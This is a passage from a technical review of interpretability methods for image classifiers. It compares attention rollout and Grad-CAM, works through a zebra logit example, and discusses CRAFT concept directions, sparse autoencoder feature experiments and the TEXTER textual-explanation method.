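Jia and colleagues found such a case in their second experiment, which used photographs of industrial products from the MVTec AD collection and networks pretrained on ImageNet. Rollout now had the worst deletion score of the four usual maps, 0.770, while Grad-CAM scored between 0.413 and 0.671 on the other networks. Yet rollout overlapped best with the true outlines of the defects, at 0.244 compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for the others.

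That good overlap is consistent with rollout's poor result on ImageNet because the two studies scored the maps differently. To measure overlap, Jia and colleagues counted the brighter half of each map as marked, while Nishankar and colleagues scored only the highest point. A diffuse map can have a defect in its brighter half even if its highest point is somewhere else.

The deletion scores from the product photographs are less certain than those from the wafers. Jia and colleagues report no random baseline for them, so part of the gap between networks may reflect how easily each network loses confidence. The networks also had to label each product as good or defective, and a patch of blank pixels may itself look like a defect. Comparing methods within the transformer avoids the first problem. RISE scored 0.656 there, rollout 0.770 and last-layer attention 0.857. Combining the layers therefore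 helped again, but without a random baseline, the scores no longer show that rollout was much better than chance.

The images and the training probably also matter. The wafer transformer learned from scratch on sparse patterns, in which a few small patches often determine the class, while the ImageNet transformer processes photographs with large objects and informative backgrounds. Jia and colleagues suggest that attention learned on ImageNet may adapt only partly to a new task, even with further training, though they can't rule out the transformer's lower accuracy as the reason.

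The two studies give conflicting advice for an ordinary vision transformer. Jia and colleagues recommend rollout as the first choice for networks with a class token, whereas Nishankar and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM and would use rollout only when stability matters more than location. Neither recommendation is safe to adopt without testing it on the network and images in question. Both maps take a fraction of a second to compute, so they are practical to compare with each other and with a random map, using a fill that removes evidence without adding any.

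## From a unit or a heat map to a whole decision

A synthesized image and a heat map can both be correct and still leave out most of a decision. Suppose a classifier's final layer has only three units, which respond to grass, stripes and harnesses, and the photograph shows a zebra wearing a harness in a meadow. Each logit is the sum of the activations multiplied by that class's weights:

| Unit | Activation | Weight for "zebra" | Contribution to "zebra" | Weight for "horse" | Contribution to "horse" |
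|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Stripes | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Harness | 2 | −1.5 | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| Logit | | | −0.5 | | 1.5 |

The network classifies the image as "horse". The grass unit is by far the most active, but it adds 0.5 to both logits, so it doesn't affect the choice. A synthesized image of this unit would correctly show grass, but not the unit's small weight. An image of the harness unit wouldn't show that harnesses count against "zebra". Maximizing the zebra logit wouldn't show this either, because the search would add stripes and leave out the harness, which decided this case.

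A heat map would correctly mark the animal's body. But the harness lies on top of the stripes, so the same patches contain evidence that adds 2 to the zebra score and evidence that subtracts 3. Even a signed map would show only the net −1, and a viewer might conclude that stripes lower the zebra score.

The table also shows that the answer would change to "zebra" if the harness activation fell from 2 to below 1.2, or if the stripes activation rose from 1 to above 1.67. Removing the grass would not change the answer. ResNet-50 has 2,048 units at this point instead of three. Anyone with access to the network can calculate their contributions in the same way, but finding out what the units stand for is hard.

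### Picturing the units that contribute most

Görgün and colleagues use relevance propagation to find the three channels in the last hidden layer that matter most to a class, then synthesize an image for each channel with VITAL. They call the result a small circuit. When the logits are just a weighted sum of this layer's channels, a channel's relevance is essentially its contribution in the table above, so the method shows both what each channel responds to and how much it contributes to the class's logit.

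The pictures for "zebra" showed stripes and fur texture, and those for a breed of dog showed legs, ears and fur of a particular colour. The pictures for "pineapple" showed groups of fruit. Görgün and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting, since many of the training photographs show pineapples in groups. Their interpretation is plausible, but testing it would require setting those channels to zero and checking whether the network still recognizes a single pineapple. The three examples also don't show how much of the class score the chosen channels account for. If "most relevant" means the largest positive contribution, the method would rank the harness last, although it determined the answer.

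### Units with several meanings

A contribution is hard to interpret if the unit responds to unrelated things. The ResNet-50 channel from the VITAL experiments, for example, responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies. If it adds 2 to a logit, that number alone doesn't show which of the two the network detected. Looking at the photograph will often make this clear, but if the photograph is of a dog, a synthesized image that shows only a burrito would be misleading.

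The opposite problem is that one feature may be spread over many units. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes the usual explanation, called superposition. A network can represent more features than it has units if each feature is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of responses across the units. With two units, for example, stripes could be the pattern (1, 0), harnesses (0, 1) and grass (0.7, 0.7). Both units then respond to grass, but one also responds to stripes and the other to harnesses. Stripes and a harness together give (1, 1), which is indistinguishable from a strong response to grass. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are present at once.

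An experiment in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* suggests that this matters more in transformers than in convolutional networks. The researchers found the six units that contributed most to each prediction, synthesized an image to excite all six, and checked whether the classifier gave this image the original label. ResNet-50 did so for 92% of the images, but a vision transformer for only 11%. With features from a sparse autoencoder instead of the network's own units, the transformer's figure rose to 99%, while ResNet-50's fell to 83%. So in the transformer, a few of these features carried information that six single units did not.

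### Concept directions and where they appear

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, look for such directions one class at a time:

1. Collect images that the network assigns to the class, including those it gets wrong.
2. Cut them into random crops and record the responses of a late layer to each crop.
3. Find a small set of directions, with no negative numbers, whose weighted sums come close to all the recorded responses. The weights can't be negative either.
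4. Multiply the amounts of the concepts by random numbers between 0 and 1, run the rest of the network, and measure how strongly each concept affects the output.
5. For a given photograph, trace the amount of each concept back to the pixels, which gives one heat map per concept.

In a three-unit layer, the directions might be (2, 1, 0) for stripes and (0, 1, 3) for grass. A crop with responses (4, 3, 3) is then 2 times the stripes direction plus 1 times the grass direction. If the crops for some direction have no clear theme, the method takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of that direction and repeats the analysis in an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged different things.

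In 2023, Fel and colleagues added synthesized images to this method. For each direction, they used MACO to generate a matching image and showed it beside the photograph patches where the concept is strongest. They did this for the main concepts of all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a ResNet-50.

In one example from the *CRAFT* paper, a ResNet-50 labels a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". An ordinary heat map shows where the evidence is but doesn't explain the mistake. The two most influential concepts CRAFT finds seem to be dirt and ski trousers, which people often wear when they shovel snow. People chose those names after looking at image crops for each concept, so the names are interpretations.

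Fel and colleagues tested the ranking of concepts by removing them from the layer's responses in order of importance and recording the logit. On more than 100,000 images, the logit fell faster with this ranking than with an older one based on gradients. This is evidence that the concepts affect the output and that step 4 ranks them better than the older method, but it does not show that the list of concepts is complete.

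They also tested whether the explanations help people predict a classifier's answers to new images. These are the average accuracies over three sessions:

| Task | No explanation | Grad-CAM | Concepts only | Concepts and their heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased classifier | 62% | 82% | 85% | 94% |
| Types of leaf | 75% | 83% | 85% | 86% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 54% | 53% | 52% |

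On the first task, knowing both what and where clearly helped more than knowing either alone. On the foxes, which the researchers chose because the classifier's mistakes are hard to understand, none of the explanations in the table helped. An explanation that is very useful for exposing a simple bias may therefore not help at all with a subtle distinction.

### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT looks for a small set of directions in each class. A sparse autoencoder looks for thousands that serve all images. It turns a layer's responses x into a longer list of features z and then back into an approximation of x:

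z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz + c

Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|. The first term measures how far the copy x̂ is from x, and the second pushes most feature values zᵢ to zero. Each column of D is the direction for one feature. Some versions replace the second term with a rule that keeps only the largest feature values.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the directions for experiments:

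1. Compute the features z and the copy x̂.
2. Record the error, x − x̂.
3. Change one feature, for example by setting it to zero.
4. Compute a new copy from the changed features.
5. Add the error back, so that only the chosen feature has changed.
6. Run the rest of the network and compare the answers.

Suppose the real responses are (4.1, 3, 2.9) and the copy, built from the two directions in the CRAFT example, is (4, 3, 3). Setting stripes to zero changes the copy to (0, 1, 3), and adding back the error gives (0.1, 1, 2.9).

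Stevens and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on a late layer of CLIP. For a photograph of a blue jay, they found a feature that seemed to represent blue feathers. When they reduced it, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In DINOv2, suppressing a "sand" feature changed the labels of sandy patches to "earth" or "water" and hardly changed the labels in the rest of the picture. These experiments directly test whether a named feature affects the output, but the examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often the method works.

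Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a more systematic test on a convolutional network that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft with 92% accuracy. Sharma chose eight features with a recognizable theme, such as cabin windows or the struts of biplanes, and took the 50 patches that excited each one most. For each patch, Sharma either blurred the surrounding part of the photograph or set the feature to zero throughout the layer:

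| Change | Average fall in the correct logit | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the region around the patch | 4.50 | 22% |
| Blur a random region | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Set the feature to zero | 0.10 | 0% |
| Set a random feature to zero | 0.00 | 0% |

The features marked important regions, but each feature accounted for very little of its region's importance. Sharma concludes that the evidence is spread over many features and positions. Each feature's share may be small partly because of the autoencoder rather than the classifier, since an autoencoder can split one visual cue among several features. Zeroing one of them leaves the others in place, whereas blurring removes everything in the region and may also confuse the network.

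A feature's link to a class was a poor guide to its importance. One feature responds mainly to rear landing gear, and all 50 of its top patches came from Boeing 737s, yet blurring those regions changed only 4% of the predictions. Blurring the regions for another feature, which responds to the fairings under the wings of several kinds of aircraft, changed 54%.

Sparse features can have several meanings too. The landing-gear feature also responded to engines. Stevens and colleagues found a DINOv2 feature that seemed to represent Brazil when they tested it on pictures of Rio de Janeiro, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps.

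An accurate copy doesn't guarantee readable features either. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* trained 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and data set. The copies captured 89% to 99% of the variation in the responses. But the paper's automated naming procedure predicted responses that had an average correlation of only 0.02 to 0.43 with the real ones. Some of the shortfall may come from the procedure, because its language model receives captions of the patches instead of the patches themselves. Other common measures of interpretability didn't agree with this score or with one another.

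*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) uses the features instead to detect unfamiliar images. A vision-language model names each feature based on the 25 images that activate it most. The method compares a new image's features with the average for the predicted class, in several layers, and flags the image if they differ too much. For a vision transformer, this separated familiar images from images of new kinds of object better, on average, than seven other methods. But the comparison doesn't test whether the features cause the classifier's answer.

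### Turning decisive features into words

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* combines several of these steps to explain a single prediction. Its method, TEXTER, works as follows:

1. Turn the classifier's final responses to the photograph into sparse features.
2. Use integrated gradients to calculate how much each feature contributes to the class logit, and keep the top six.
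3. Use MACO to synthesize an image that excites all six.
4. Translate the classifier's responses to that image into CLIP's format, using a linear map trained on ImageNet photographs.
5. Have two language models propose about 130 short phrases for the class, one of them after seeing the photograph.
6. Return the three phrases that CLIP considers closest to the translated responses.

If only a weighted sum follows the features, step 2 gives the same kind of contribution as the zebra table. But step 3 adds up the six activations without using their contributions, so the final words don't show how much each feature mattered. The method also drops features that count against the class.

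When a classifier mistook a water snake for a stick insect, TEXTER returned phrases such as "slender antennae" and "slender body segments". The researchers suggest that the network took twigs in the background for an insect's limbs. For the correct class, "water snake", it returned "slithering through vegetation", so some evidence for that class was apparently present too.

To test whether the phrases name things that affect the answer, the researchers used another model to find the region of the photograph that fits each phrase, then ran deletion and insertion tests on these regions. They compared TEXTER with phrases drawn at random from the same list:

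| Classifier | Insertion, random phrases | Insertion, TEXTER | Deletion, random phrases | Deletion, TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.482 | 0.490 | 0.300 | 0.280 |
| Vision transformer | 0.384 | 0.405 | 0.292 | 0.270 |

TEXTER did slightly better on both tests. Random phrases are hard to beat here because they also describe the class. The test is coarse, since "cat body" and "striped pattern" may cover nearly the same pixels. The researchers also acknowledge that the method can't return a phrase that isn't on the list. If a classifier relied on a photographer's watermark and neither language model proposed "watermark", the explanation would be some other phrase.

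### Interactions and changed answers

In the zebra example, each unit's contribution is independent of the others. This isn't true of earlier layers, and a ranking of features may not show how they combine. CRAFT measures a concept's importance by its total Sobol index, the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if all the other concepts were fixed. The index includes the effects of interactions but doesn't show which concepts interact. Suppose the output is m₁m₂ + m₃m₄, where each m is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets the amount of one concept. Every concept has an index of about 0.29. If the output is m₁m₃ + m₂m₄ instead, all four indices are the same, although different concepts now interact.

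Changing features one at a time can miss redundant evidence, as SaCo can. Sharma proposes removing groups of related features, but someone would have to choose the groups. An autoencoder with 24,576 features has about 302 million possible pairs, although only a small fraction of those pairs are active in any one photograph.

The decision may also depend partly on information outside the named features. In the experiments by Stevens and colleagues, step 5 restores whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. This makes the test of a single feature fairer, but the restored part is unnamed and could still affect the predicted class.

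Finding what would have changed the answer is harder still. Setting the harness unit to zero and leaving the other two alone raises the zebra logit to 2.5. In a real photograph of the same animal without its harness, more of the coat would be visible, and the stripes unit might rise from 1 to 1.5, giving a logit of 3.5. Perhaps no photograph produces the internal state in the first calculation. Editing the photograph avoids this problem but may change several features at once. A convincing answer would need both experiments and a check that the edit changes the named features as expected.
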